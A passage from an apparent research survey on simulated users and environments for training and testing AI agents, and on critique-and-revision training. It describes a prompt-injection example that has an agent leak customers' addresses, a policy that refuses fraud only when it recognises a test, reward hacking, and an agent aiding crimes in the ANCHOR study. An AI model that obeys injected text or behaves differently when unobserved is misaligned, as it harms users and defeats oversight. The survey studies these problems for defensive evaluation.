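The team then froze the simulator and trained agents in conversation with it. The agent sees only the public messages. In one version, a coaching model also reads the simulated user's private thought and next message, and writes a note on how the agent could have done better. A copy of the agent reads the note and scores the reply that the agent has already given, word by word. Each word $y$ then gets a training weight $g$:

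$$g = \sigma\big(\beta[\log \pi(y \mid H, h) - \log \pi(y \mid H)]\big)$$

$H$ is the conversation so far, including the earlier words of the reply, $h$ is the note, $\pi$ is the probability the agent gives the word, and $\sigma$ maps the result to between 0 and 1. When $\beta$ is 1, the weight is 0.67 if the note doubles a word's probability and 0.33 if it halves it. The method therefore still reinforces words that the note makes less likely, but less strongly, and any penalties come from the ordinary task reward.

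Phan and colleagues tested the agents in eight environments, three of them absent from training, with nine simulated users that were not used in training. Agents trained with GPT-5.5 as the user averaged 26.10. Those trained with MIMESIS averaged 29.54, and coaching raised this to 31.09. Switching to MIMESIS and adding coaching each improved scores with all nine test users, although the switch added only 1.46 points when Claude Opus 5 was the test user.

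All nine test users were models, so these results don't establish that the agents serve people better. Testing this with people is feasible. Phan and colleagues cite a separate experiment in which Suh and colleagues had 283 people try assistants trained with different simulators. The method also raises a concern for oversight, because a coach that knows what the user privately thinks can teach an agent to please the user, and a user who cannot check the work may be pleased with a wrong answer.

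### Generated tool environments

Li, Jin and colleagues distinguish environments written as code from environments in which a neural network produces each response. A neural network can respond to almost anything an agent does, but not always consistently. A program handles fewer actions but responds the same way every time, which makes it easier to attach a dependable reward.

*AgentDoG 1.5* (2026), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, describes generating both logs and programs for safety training. For each log, the developers choose one of 15 sources of risk, one of 21 ways for the agent to fail, one of 11 kinds of harm, and some tools from a library of several thousand. A planning model outlines the user's task, the steps and the point at which the risk enters. The same outline can produce a safe and an unsafe version. In the refund case, the order record might contain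 a hidden instruction to send out other customers' addresses. The agent obeys the instruction in the unsafe version, but ignores it and finishes the refund in the safe one.

The team fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, on 28,705 safe logs that passed a filter and 50,000 ordinary examples of tool use. The table gives percentages. Lower is better in the first two results columns, and higher is better in the other three.

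| Training data | Harm score (AgentHarm) | Successful attacks (AgentSecurityBench) | Ordinary tasks completed (AgentDojo) | Ordinary tasks completed (AgentDyn) | Correct function calls (BFCL) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5 | 90.4 | 77.2 | 49.4 | 76.0 |
| Ordinary tool use | 45.6 | 85.2 | 36.1 | 25.0 | 83.2 |
| With unfiltered safety logs | 31.9 | 34.7 | 38.5 | 6.1 | 78.7 |
| With filtered safety logs | 20.3 | 23.8 | 42.5 | 6.1 | 81.1 |

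The gains in safety are large, but so is the loss of usefulness. *AgentDoG 1.5* emphasises that the model still calls functions correctly, yet on AgentDyn it completes only 6.1% of ordinary tasks. The success rate of attacks there also falls, from 12.1% to 1.0%, but this is weaker evidence of safety when the agent completes so few tasks. The ordinary tool-use data also contributes to the loss of usefulness. On AgentDojo, it accounts for the whole loss by itself, and adding safety logs recovers a little.

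For reinforcement learning, the team has models write small Python programs. In the refund case, such a program would hold a table of orders as its state and provide functions to look up an order and issue a refund. A rule would then compare the final table with the correct one. These programs leave out most of what a real shop's software does, but an ordinary eight-core machine can run more than 10,000 of them at once.

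Each clean task has risky counterparts. In one kind the user makes a harmful request, and in the other an attacker hides instructions in the environment. Write $U$ for the rule's score for usefulness and $S$ for a safety score from the AgentDoG judge. The reward is $U$ on clean tasks and $S$ on harmful requests. When the attack is in the environment, it is

$$R = 0.25\,U S + 0.25\,S + 0.5\,U$$

If both scores run from 0 to 1, finishing the refund and ignoring the hidden instruction earns 1. Safely doing nothing earns 0.25, while finishing the refund and also leaking the addresses earns 0.5. This discourages the policy from refusing everything, but until it learns to finish the task and ignore the attack, it earns more by finishing the task and giving in to the attack than by stopping. The team reports that following the fine-tuning with reinforcement learning in these programs improves safety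 further while preserving general usefulness.

The safety score depends on the judge's accuracy. The standard four-billion-parameter judge classified 72.4% of 1,000 generated logs correctly. It missed about a fifth of the unsafe logs, and its published precision implies that it flagged about 35% of the safe ones.

### Planning coverage

A grid is a simple way to plan which situations to generate. Developers list the features that should vary, and each combination of values becomes a cell.

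| Feature | Values | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Domain | health, law, finance, education, software, shops, research, housing, public services, family life | 10 |
| Conflict | user against a third party, user against an employer's rule, honesty against kindness, present wish against long-term interest, instruction against the law | 5 |
| Stakes | inconvenience, recoverable loss, lasting loss, danger to life | 4 |
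| Tools | none, can look things up, can act | 3 |

This makes 10 × 5 × 4 × 3 = 600 cells. The blender example falls in the cell for shops, an employer's rule, inconvenience and a policy that can act.

Assigning five scenarios to each of the grid's 600 cells takes 3,000 scenarios and leaves no cell empty. Asking a model for 3,000 varied scenarios without assigning them to cells could leave many empty. If the model puts 90% of them in 60 cells and spreads the other 300 at random over the remaining 540, about 310 cells will stay empty on average, which is more than half the grid.

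Fifty well-chosen scenarios can include every pair of values, such as every domain with every conflict and every level of stakes with every tool setting, but not every combination of three. They may therefore miss a policy that behaves badly only when it gives health advice, lives are at stake and it can take actions.

Developers can start with an equal number of scenarios in each cell, but some cells need more because mistakes there do more harm or because the current policy often fails there. AgentDoG thins out common categories and keeps rare ones where the log clearly supports the label, without making the numbers equal. Keeping one whole domain out of training is also worthwhile. If developers hold out only scattered cells, the policy will have seen each of their values in other cells during training, and a good score may mean only that it can recombine familiar parts.

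### Limits of a full grid

Five scenarios in a cell can all have the same plot. A generator might reuse one plot across all ten domains, such as a junior employee discovering a problem that a superior wants kept quiet. The policy can then learn that plot, even though the scenarios have different labels. Liu, Yang and colleagues illustrated the variety of their data by charting the main verbs and objects in the instructions. Such a chart would show "hide the invoice" and "delete the test result" as different, although both may come from the same plot.

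A grid also contains only the features its designers thought of. The one above leaves out whether the user is lying, how long the conversation has lasted and what country it takes place in. AgentDoG had to add risks when it extended its categories to two newer kinds of agent. For OpenClaw, which keeps information between sessions, it added risks such as contaminated memory and bypassed approvals. For the coding agent Codex, it added malicious files in a code repository. An agent could have performed well in every cell of the original scheme without facing these risks.

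Developers also can't be sure that a scenario belongs in its cell. *AgentDoG 1.5* compared how well models could name the way an agent had failed in an unsafe log. The best model was right 27.5% of the time, and GPT-5.4 was right 13.5% of the time. Either the models are poor at this or the logs don't clearly show the failures they were meant to show. In both cases, label counts are a poor guide to what the data contains. Li, Jin and colleagues find that researchers have good methods for checking whether an environment works correctly, but have done much less work on measuring its variety, complexity and fidelity.

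Filling every cell can make the data less realistic. Few conversations about family life combine an employer's rule, danger to life and a model with no tools. A generator that has to produce five of them will probably produce contrived plots and state the danger in the first line, whereas a real user might mention it in passing or not at all. Developers would do better to leave such a cell empty and record the gap than to train on contrived examples.

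## Testing whether a simulation resembles the real setting

Faults in a simulation are easier to see when developers compare a batch of simulated episodes with real records than when they read a single scenario. The scenarios may cover too little of what happens in practice. The simulated people may be caricatures, or know things that nobody in their position would know. The policy may also recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave differently as a result.

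Suppose the shop has 5,000 real refund conversations on file. If coverage is poor, some of them will resemble nothing in the generated set, such as those about gifts that somebody else paid for. If the characters are poor, simulated customers will behave differently from real ones in the same situation. For example, every simulated customer might give the order number in the first message and admit to dropping the blender as soon as the agent asks, while many real customers do neither. Even when the situation and the customer are both accurate, evaluation awareness can change the policy's behavior. It may refuse a suspicious refund in the simulation but grant the same refund to a real customer, whether or not its written reasoning mentions a test.

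Generating more scenarios helps only with coverage. A developer who adds 50,000 conversations with the same over-polite customer still has an over-polite customer.

The two studies that Liu and colleagues cited in their 2024 survey against narrow and over-simplified simulations are both mainly about the characters.

### Caricatured people

In *CoMPosT*, Cheng, Piccardi and Yang (2023) aim to measure when a simulated member of a social group becomes a caricature. They define a caricature as a simulation that can be distinguished from what the model writes for an unspecified person and that exaggerates the group's typical features at the expense of the topic. Groups do differ on some topics, so being distinguishable is not a fault in itself.

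Cheng and colleagues had GPT-4 write 100 forum comments for each combination of a persona and a topic, such as a nonbinary person on computers. For comparison, it also wrote comments on computers by "a person", and comments by a nonbinary person on no stated topic. The researchers converted each comment into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They then trained a classifier on 80% of the comments to distinguish those by the persona from those by "a person", and tested it on the other 20%. Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5.

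To measure exaggeration, they found the words most typical of the persona without a topic and those most typical of the topic without a persona. The difference between the average embeddings of these two sets of words gives a direction that runs from the topic towards the persona. Let $c$ be the average similarity between a set of comments and that direction. Then

$$\text{exaggeration} = \frac{c(\text{persona and topic}) - c(\text{topic only})}{c(\text{persona only}) - c(\text{topic only})}$$

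If the similarities are 0.30 for the persona on computers, 0.10 for the unspecified person on computers and 0.50 for the persona alone, the exaggeration is (0.30 − 0.10)/(0.50 − 0.10), or 0.5. The comments are then halfway between a discussion of computers and a discussion of being nonbinary.

The test covered 15 personas and 30 pairs of topics, each pair with a general and a specific version. The classifier distinguished every persona at better than chance. In the forum setting, exaggeration was worst for nonbinary, Black, Hispanic, Middle-Eastern and conservative personas. In an interview setting, 80-year-olds replaced Black personas among the worst five. Men and women were the least caricatured. General, uncontroversial topics produced the most caricature, led by health, then philosophy and religion, education, relationships, and finance. When the team made the health topic more specific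 in five steps, the caricature decreased.

This last result fits poorly with the 2024 survey, which cited the study as evidence against narrow scenes. Cheng and colleagues recommend nearly the opposite, more specific topics. Their personas were bare labels, so on a vague topic the model probably had little else to write about. In the refund scenarios, "an 80-year-old customer has a complaint" could lead to a caricature, while "an 80-year-old customer received the 110-volt model" gives the character something besides age to talk about.

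The measure has a serious gap because it compares the model's writing only with its other writing. It cannot show whether real conservatives write about health the way GPT-4 portrays them. It also misses stereotypes that appear whether or not the model is given a topic. For example, GPT-4's comments as "a woman" included delight at a new vacuum cleaner, yet that persona scored low for caricature.

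### Characters who know too much

Zhou, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Is this the real life?*, tested what happens when one model writes every speaker's lines. They used Sotopia, a collection of 90 social situations and 40 characters with jobs, personalities and secrets. Each character has a private goal. In one situation, a seller asks $100 for an antique chair and the other character wants to pay $80.

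In the script condition, one model saw both characters' goals and wrote the whole conversation at once. In the agent condition, a separate copy of the model played each character, saw only that character's information, and took turns with the other copy. In a third condition, the agents were still separate, but each could see the other's goals and secrets. The team ran 450 conversations per condition with each of two models, GPT-3.5 and Mixtral-8x7B, both long outdated. GPT-4 then rated from 0 to 10 how well the characters had achieved their goals.

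Scripts scored significantly higher than separate agents with private information. When two strangers at a party had to work out which friend they had in common, agents that could see each other's secrets did about as well as the scripts, so the missing information had been the obstacle. In bargaining, agents still did worse than the scripts even when they could see each other's secrets. The scripted characters kept reaching a deal, while separate agents tended to walk away when a deal looked unlikely.

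Human raters also found the scripts more natural, partly because the separate agents were long-winded. Developers who choose a simulator by how well its conversations read would therefore pick the one with less realistic information.

The team then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on 1,252 scripts from 269 new situations and tested it as separate agents, each with private information. The model fully picked up the scripts' style, and raters no longer found the scripts more natural than its conversations. Its goal scores improved overall but stayed significantly below those of the scripts, and they barely changed in the mutual-friend task. In the scripts, the common friend's name first came up 13% of the way through the conversation on average, compared with 39% for separate agents, because the script writer already knew it. The fine-tuned model also brought up names early, but it didn't know who the common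 friend was, so it opened by asking about one named person after another instead of finding out what the two characters had in common.

Bargaining scores rose considerably after fine-tuning, but so did the share of conversations between separate agents that ended in a sale, from 30% to 93%. In scripted conversations, the share was 94%. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the model had learned to agree rather than to negotiate. That is the most likely explanation, although without a figure for how often people close such sales, 30% could be as unrealistic as 94%.

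A model trained on scripted refund conversations could pick up the same fault. The scriptwriter knows that the customer dropped the blender, so the scripted agent asks about a fall in its first reply. The trained model then asks every customer about a fall, including those whose blender arrived broken.

One model can play all the parts without causing this if some information stays hidden from each character, as in Pang and colleagues' MATRIX. The information in the prompt when the model writes each line is what matters, and papers often leave it out. The 2024 team had to read the code of one well-known simulation to find it, and they propose that researchers publish a "simulation card" with such details.

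### Simulated customers compared with people

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with human ones. In the study, 451 people played the customer in 165 airline and shop tasks from τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark. Then 31 models played the same role, and the same agent served both the people and the models.

For each feature of the customers' behaviour, such as politeness, they compared a simulated value $M$ with the human value $H$:

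$$\text{similarity} = 100 \times \frac{2\min(M, H)}{M + H}$$

If people use 30 polite words per conversation and simulated customers use 60, the similarity is 100 × 60/90, or about 67. The team also compared customers' ratings of the agent and its success rate on tasks of similar difficulty, then averaged all the results into an index from 0 to 100. The first row below compares groups of people with each other, which gives a realistic ceiling for the index.

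| Customer | Style | Sharing information | Clarifying | Reacting to errors | Ratings of the agent | Gap in success (points) | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 87.4 | 97.9 | 88.0 | 93.5 | 97.4 | 8.1 | 92.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45.1 | 86.6 | 74.5 | 87.6 | 74.3 | 11.9 | 76.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 47.3 | 77.4 | 73.3 | 88.1 | 72.1 | 17.2 | 73.5 |
| GPT-4o | 31.5 | 84.4 | 74.6 | 72.4 | 73.7 | 9.6 | 71.2 |
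| Qwen2.5-7B | 35.2 | 70.9 | 75.4 | 74.8 | 73.3 | 12.5 | 69.5 |
| UserLM-8B (trained to imitate users) | 30.8 | 50.8 | 56.8 | 80.0 | 67.4 | 14.0 | 62.0 |

DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest index of the 31 simulators. The simulators matched people most closely on the agent's success rate. With GPT-4o as the customer, the agent's results differed from those with people by 9.6 points on average, only slightly more than the 8.1 points between groups of people. GPT-5.1 reacted to the agent's errors almost as people did. But every simulator's style was very different from people's, and all of them rated the agent too generously or too erratically. GPT-5.1 overrated how human the agent seemed by 55% of the rating scale and the agent's overall performance by 18%.

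A developer who only wants a rough success rate could use GPT-4o to simulate customers. But a developer who wants the policy to learn how to calm annoyed customers needs a simulator that produces them, and these simulators rarely do. Averages can also hide a lack of variety. For example, a simulator whose customers all write 20-word messages has the same average message length as a population in which half write 5 words and half write 35. The paper *Position* argues that language models used in social simulation tend towards one "average persona", and that researchers often don't validate their simulations for this kind of variety.

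The 451 human participants were paid to act out written instructions and had not actually lost money on a flight, so real customers may differ from the simulators even more. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, and likewise found that simulated users are more polite and ask more questions than people do.

Zhou and colleagues report that more capable models are not reliably better simulators and that special training didn't help. All four models they tested that were trained for user simulation or human-like behaviour scored below Qwen2.5-7B, a small general model. Phan and colleagues, who built the trained simulator MIMESIS, report better results for such training. With GPT-5.5 as the agent, every trained simulator they tried gave a success rate within 10.3 points of the rate with people, while every off-the-shelf model was off by at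 least 14.9. The off-the-shelf models made the agent look better than it was, except for two small ones that made it look worse. Phan and colleagues also report that MIMESIS beat GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5 on four tests of realism, including the index above. MIMESIS is their own system, so an outside replication would be useful. Trained simulators are also trained for quite different purposes, so developers have to test the one they plan to use.

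Simulations have also had some success outside customer service. Researchers have used language models to reproduce published results from social experiments and opinion surveys, but Cheng and colleagues point out that the models may have memorised those results from their training data.

Over-generous ratings matter most for oversight because a simulated user's approval can serve as a reward. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) gives an example based on a real request for a YouTube channel package with a name, logo, description and banner. The image tool failed in two simulated replays of the request. One agent still delivered image files and the other supplied only prompts for making them, but the simulated user approved of both about equally. Training on that approval would give a policy little extra reward for delivering the files.

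Replacing the simulated user's opinion with a rule does not solve the problem. τ-bench checks whether the database ends in exactly the right state, and Zhou's team found that this check was largely unrelated to how people rated the quality of the service. The rule may well give the right result for a refund, but it doesn't measure whether the customer had to explain the problem four times.

### When the policy recognises a test

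Researchers measure evaluation awareness in two main ways. They can ask a model whether a transcript comes from a test, which measures whether it can tell, or they can search its reasoning during a task for signs that it thought, without being asked, that it was being tested. A model that can recognize a test when asked may not consider the possibility during a task, or may notice the test without writing that down.

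*EvalDetectBench* (2026) takes the first approach. Twelve models read transcripts and estimated the probability that each was an evaluation. The benchmark scores them by AUROC, the chance that a model gives a higher probability to a random test transcript than to a random one from real use. Guessing gives 0.5. Four open models scored between 0.78 and 0.81, and the leading commercial models were also well above chance. On some of the benchmarks included, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview gave an average probability above 0.83. On GDPval, a set of realistic work tasks, GPT-5.4 more often disregarded the evaluation framing and judged by the task itself, while the Claude and Gemini models treated explicit signs of evaluation as decisive.

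The second approach needs a baseline from real use, because models sometimes suspect a test when there is none. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often Beam mentioned being tested during safety evaluations with how often it did so in ordinary traffic. Another model, GLM-5.3-Flash, did the labelling. The rates were consistent except on the jailbreak evaluation, which tests whether the model can be talked into breaking its rules. This is a good result for the other evaluations, but the report rightly cautions that a model's failure to mention a test is not evidence that it is unaware of one.

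The labelling takes care because a search for the word "test" would flag a coding agent that was only running software tests. *Trilemma* (2026), a study of agents with conflicting duties, instructs its judges not to flag moral deliberation, suspicions that a colleague is testing the agent, or phrases such as "a test of my judgement". The judges see only the agent's reasoning, and another judge lists each sentence that treats the scenario as fictional.

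Suppose a policy recognises 80% of the shop's test scenarios as tests. It grants fraudulent refunds in 1% of the scenarios it recognises and in 20% of the rest. The measured fraud rate is then 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 20%, or 4.8%. With real customers, where the policy doesn't suspect a test, the rate is about 20%. Developers might discard every episode in which the policy mentions a test. If it does so in half of the scenarios it recognises, the rate in the remaining episodes is 7.3%, which is still far too low.

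*The Evaluation Differential* (2026) argues that such tests remain informative but that developers have to limit what they claim from them. In this example, they could claim that the policy can refuse fraudulent refunds, but not that it does so when deployed. Training has a similar problem. If all the scenarios that reward honesty look artificial, the policy can earn full reward by being honest only when a scenario looks artificial.

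### Making scenarios harder to recognise

Before developers can fix a scenario, they need to know which part reveals that it is simulated. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, separates clues in the task from clues in the environment. The institute collected records of its own staff using Claude Code, a coding agent, so that it could compare its tests with real tasks in a real environment. If a model becomes suspicious when given an ordinary task from those records in the simulated environment, the clue must be in the environment. In the shop scenario, it might be an order database with only three customers. If the model becomes suspicious only when a customer offers it a bribe, the clue is in the task.

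Much of the work on environments concerns Petri, a tool from Anthropic in which an auditor model invents a situation and plays the user and the tools for the model under test. The instructions, tools and code that the auditor makes up often contain signs that the situation is simulated. Petri 2.0 added a filter that scores each of the auditor's moves for realism and has the auditor revise those that score too low.

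Anthropic measures realism with a "realism win rate". A model sees a test transcript next to a real one and picks the one that looks real. If test transcripts win 50% of the time, the model can't tell the two apart. This measure can catch awareness that a model never mentions during a task, but it is less reliable than it looks. Menon found in *Measuring eval awareness* that judges favour whichever transcript comes second. Pairwise comparisons also suggested more realism than the same judges' separate scores, by 4 to 7 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 28 to 45 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The reference sets can also be small; *Improving audit realism with inference time compute* compares audits against 20 chatbot conversations and 20 Claude Code transcripts.

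Other teams start from real records. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) describes two such methods. LURE replays a real session with an agent and adds the test request at the end. Deployment simulation cuts real, anonymised conversations short and has the new model write the next reply. Models suspect a test in these simulations about as rarely as in normal use. However, deployment simulation covers only situations that have already come up, so a shop can't use it to test how its agent handles a bribe if no customer has tried to bribe it.

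*Trace2Eval* (2026) rebuilds the files that a coding agent had when a real user gave it a task. The rebuilding agent agreed with human annotators in 96 of 100 cases about whether the task needed existing files. For the 57 cases that did, people checked the rebuilt files for missing material, invented material, and files that the original agent had created while solving the task. The last check matters because a workspace that already contains part of the solution may look realistic but make the test worthless.

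*ANCHOR* (Song and Qi, 2026) tests whether agents will help persistent malicious users commit crimes taken from American court records. In one experiment, Song and Qi added an invented workspace with instructions for a plausible project, ordinary office files such as expense reports and meeting notes, and working imitations of internal company software. To keep hints of the crime out of the files, one model reduced the scenario to the user's role, industry and daily tools, and a second model wrote the files from that summary alone.

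They ran 30 tasks on Claude Code using Claude Haiku 4.5, with and without these additions. Other models scored the results from 0 to 100.

| | Without added realism | With added realism |
|---|---|---|
| Help given towards the harmful task | 98.6 | 88.2 |
| Scale of harm the output could enable | 65.7 | 83.7 |
| Going beyond what the user asked | 29.6 | 55.2 |

The agent refused nothing in either condition, so the experiment can't show whether realism affects refusals. Song and Qi attribute the larger potential harm to more complete work in a realistic setting, but a simpler explanation could be that the agent had more files and software to work with. They changed three things at once and report harm scores for the two conditions, but not evaluation awareness. The experiment does establish that a bare environment can give a misleading picture of what an agent will do, and that picture was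 too favourable on two of the three measures.

### A check developers can run

The shop's developers could compare 200 real refund conversations, used with customers' permission, with 200 simulated ones. For each set, they would record how many turns the conversations last, when the order number appears, how often customers get annoyed or give up, and how often the agent succeeds. They should compare the spread of each figure as well as the average. They should also find the most similar simulated conversation for each real one and read the real ones that have no close match, since these are the gaps in the simulation's coverage.

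The simulation could match the real conversations on all these counts and still be wrong. For example, it may have the right share of angry customers and of dishonest ones but none who are both. The real conversations also come from the shop's current agent, and customers may respond differently to a new one. Those conversations also include few of the rare, serious cases that developers most need to simulate.

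Next, people who don't know the source of each conversation try to pick out the real ones. They should judge which conversations are real rather than which seem more natural, because raters in the 2024 study found the less realistic scripts more natural. General ratings of plausibility are weaker evidence. In *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026), 100 participants gave a set of test scenarios an average realism score of 4.10 out of 5, but that score does not measure whether a model could distinguish the scenarios from real use. If raters see the conversations in pairs, each pair should appear in both orders to cancel the order preference that Menon found.

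A classifier can also be trained to tell simulated conversations from real ones, and it can check more of them than human raters can. Developers should keep every version of a scenario on the same side of the split between training and testing, or the classifier may just recognise the plot. They should also remove trivial clues such as timestamps. If the classifier succeeds, the features it relied on show what to fix. If it gets 50% right on 100 unseen conversations, the margin of error is about 10 points either way, so its real accuracy could be 60%. Even a much larger test would show only that these raters and this classifier found no difference. The policy may be better at detecting one, so developers should also prompt it to classify the conversations. This measures only what the policy can report when prompted, and its behaviour may still be affected by a clue that it doesn't report.

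Finally, the developers should test the trained policy on situations built by another method. If a model wrote the training scenarios, the test could use real conversations cut off just before the agent's decision, or cases that staff write from past incidents. A sharp drop in performance would suggest that the policy had learned patterns specific to the generator. A good score is reassuring, but it doesn't show how the policy would behave in situations that neither method produces. If the same model wrote both the training and test scenarios, both may leave out the same kinds of situations. If the same judge labelled both, the policy can score well by repeating the judge's mistakes.

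## Producing better answers by critique and revision

The policy's first answer to a scenario may be poor, even when the scenario is realistic. Developers can have a model criticise and rewrite the answer, then train the policy on the revision. Whether the revision deserves more trust than the original depends mostly on what the model could see or check while revising.

### Constitutional AI

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) set out to train a harmless assistant without human labels for harm. They started with a model trained only to be helpful, using human feedback, so its first answers to harmful requests were usually harmful.

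In one example, a user asks for help getting into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends a fictitious app. A fixed instruction then tells the model to find anything harmful, unethical or illegal in its answer, and it replies that hacking someone's wifi invades their privacy and may be illegal. Another instruction tells it to rewrite the answer without the harmful content, and the new answer advises strongly against hacking and warns of legal trouble. Only the request and the rewritten answer go into training, so the policy learns to give the better answer straight away.

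Each principle in this stage pairs an instruction to criticise with one to revise. The team wrote 16, many of them similar, and drew one at random for each round. They ran four rounds on each of 182,831 prompts, producing about 731,000 revisions. People wrote 42,496 of the prompts and a model wrote the rest. The team then fine-tuned a fresh pretrained model on the revisions from all four rounds, along with ordinary helpful answers to keep it useful.

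The next stage replaces human preference labels for harm with labels from a model. The fine-tuned model writes two answers to a harmful prompt. A feedback model then compares them against one of 16 further principles, and the probabilities it assigns to each answer become the label. If it gives "A" a probability of 0.36 and "B" 0.09, the label is 0.36/(0.36 + 0.09), or 0.8 in favour of A. When the feedback model wrote out its reasoning first, it gave one answer nearly all the probability every time, so the team limited those labels to between 0.4 and 0.6. Without the limit, the policy learned to give extreme answers. The team trained a reward model on 182,831 of these comparisons and 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness, then used it for reinforcement learning.

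Crowdworkers compared the resulting models in conversation. At a given level of helpfulness, the model that had gone through both stages was less harmful than one trained on human labels for harm. After the first stage, which used revision alone, the model was both less helpful and more harmful than the one trained on human labels. The comparison somewhat favoured the new method, because the raters had instructions to prefer answers that explained an objection over evasive ones, whereas the older human labels came from a period when workers had rewarded evasion.

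Training for too long produced reward hacking. The policy began adding phrases such as "you are valued and worthy" to its answers to hostile prompts, whether or not they suited the question.

Bai and colleagues also tested whether the critiques were necessary. Small models' revisions were less harmful when the models wrote a critique first, but for large models critiquing first made no noticeable difference. The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, even when the revision was an improvement. The team kept them because they might make the model's reasoning more transparent. That is a weak reason if the model would have made the same revision without the critique.

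### What a second look can add

A model can improve its answer by revising it without any outside information if checking an answer is easier than producing one. In Boolean satisfiability (SAT), for example, a solver looks for true-or-false values that make a logical formula true. A formula with 30 variables has over a billion possible combinations of values, but checking one only requires substituting it into the formula.

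A critic may also see information that the model writing the answer did not, such as a shop's returns policy or a written principle. Developers should then ask why they didn't give that information to the first model. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, re-examined a self-revision method that had apparently raised scores on a constrained writing task from 44.0 to 67.0. The method's feedback prompt had explained the task better than its opening prompt did. When the opening prompt included the full instructions, first answers scored 81.8, and revision lowered the score to 75.1.

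This objection applies only partly to Constitutional AI, because the policy has to behave well later without seeing the principle. But a model that saw the principle before answering might have produced equally good training data with one call instead of nine.

Tools can supply information that neither the author nor the critic had. *What's Wrong with Your Code Generated by Large Language Models?* (2024) describes a repair method in which a model receives its own faulty program, the original problem, a list of bug types and the compiler's error messages. The model has to find the cause of the fault before rewriting the code. Because the method starts from programs that have already failed, it can't spoil working ones, which is a risk when a model reviews all its answers.

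### Self-correction without outside feedback

Huang and colleagues tested whether models from 2023 could improve their reasoning unaided. Each model answered a question, reviewed its answer, and answered again using its review, for up to two rounds. In a separate condition, the researchers used the answer key to stop the process as soon as the model was right.

| Accuracy (%) | First answer | After two unaided rounds | With the answer key |
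|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school mathematics | 75.9 | 74.7 | 84.3 |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8 | 41.8 | 89.7 |
| GPT-4, school mathematics | 95.5 | 89.0 | 97.5 |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0 | 80.0 | 85.5 |

The gains in the last column depend on the answer key, because the model keeps every right answer and guesses again only at the others. Earlier papers had reported similar gains as evidence of self-correction. But on the common-sense questions, which have five options each, a model that started at 75.8% and then picked randomly among the options it hadn't tried would reach 87.9% after two more guesses, close to GPT-3.5's 89.7%.

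Without the answer key, the models could not reliably tell whether their reasoning was right. When GPT-3.5 changed its answer to a mathematics problem, it was more likely to replace a right answer with a wrong one than to correct a mistake. The wording of the review prompt also affected accuracy. On common-sense questions, one prompt lowered GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy from 84.0% to 81.5% in the first round, while another lowered it to 74.5%.

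### Training a model to correct itself

Those models had no special training in self-correction. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) first tried to train self-correction with SFT. They had Gemini 1.5 Flash solve competition mathematics problems, told it that there might be an error, and collected its second attempts. One training set contained successful corrections, and another paired wrong solutions with right ones to the same problem. They also tried adding examples in which both attempts were right. The last two columns of the table give shares of all problems.

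| SFT data | First attempt right (%) | Second attempt right (%) | Wrong to right (%) | Right to wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6 | 41.4 | 4.6 | 15.8 |
| Successful repairs | 55.4 | 41.2 | 5.4 | 19.6 |
| Successful repairs, plus right answers kept right | 53.6 | 54.0 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| Wrong and right solutions paired | 52.4 | 54.2 | 5.4 | 3.6 |
| Paired solutions, plus right answers kept right | 55.0 | 55.0 | 0 | 0 |

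A model trained only on successful repairs gets no examples of correct answers that should be left unchanged, so it keeps turning correct answers into wrong ones. Adding such examples helped, but in the last row the model stopped correcting anything.

As SFT on paired solutions went on, the policy got better at correcting the original model's errors but much worse at correcting its own. Developers who collect critiques and revisions once and then train on them for a long time should expect the same problem, because the policy's mistakes will come to differ from those in the examples.

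The team's own method, SCoRe, uses reinforcement learning on the policy's current attempts. The first stage rewards correct second attempts while keeping first attempts close to the original model's. Without that restriction, the policy can learn to give its best answer first and then repeat it. The second stage rewards correct answers on both attempts and adds a bonus for improvement from the first to the second.

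SCoRe reduced the share of right answers turned wrong from 15.8% to 1.4%. Kumar and colleagues report a 15.6-point improvement in self-correction on these problems, but the original model lost 11.2 points on its second attempt, so the trained model gains only about 4.4 points from its second attempt. The reward also came from comparing each answer with a reference solution, so SCoRe relies heavily on outside help during training, though it needs none afterward. On a safety report, a fallible judge would have to supply the reward.

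### Results with newer models

Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, retested unaided revision with newer models and found improvements on most tasks. The gains were largest on SAT, where revision removed about 66% of errors on average. Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy there rose from 75.6% to 93.6%, and no right answers became wrong. On multiple-choice questions from a hard reasoning benchmark, the same model's accuracy fell from 35.0% to 34.5%. Revision helped more on the parts of that benchmark where other models had rated the answers as easier to verify.

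These results qualify Huang's conclusion but don't overturn it. The title of the 2023 paper is now too broad, but models still correct themselves best on tasks where answers are easy to check. The strongest models gained little on the harder reasoning questions, perhaps because they already correct themselves while working out the first answer. Stav and colleagues did not test whether a model would have done as well by answering several times and taking the most common answer.

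### Reflection among agents

Reflection is a looser term than revision. It can mean that a model reconsiders its earlier answers, or only that it writes an assessment of them.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Collaboration Mechanisms for LLM Agents*, studied groups of three GPT-3.5 agents that worked on a question for three rounds. In a debate round, the agents exchanged answers and responded to one another. In a reflection round, each agent reviewed and refined its own earlier answers. The team tried all eight sequences of debate and reflection with four groups, which differed in how many agents were told to be overconfident or easy-going. These traits made little difference to accuracy. The table shows averages across the four groups.

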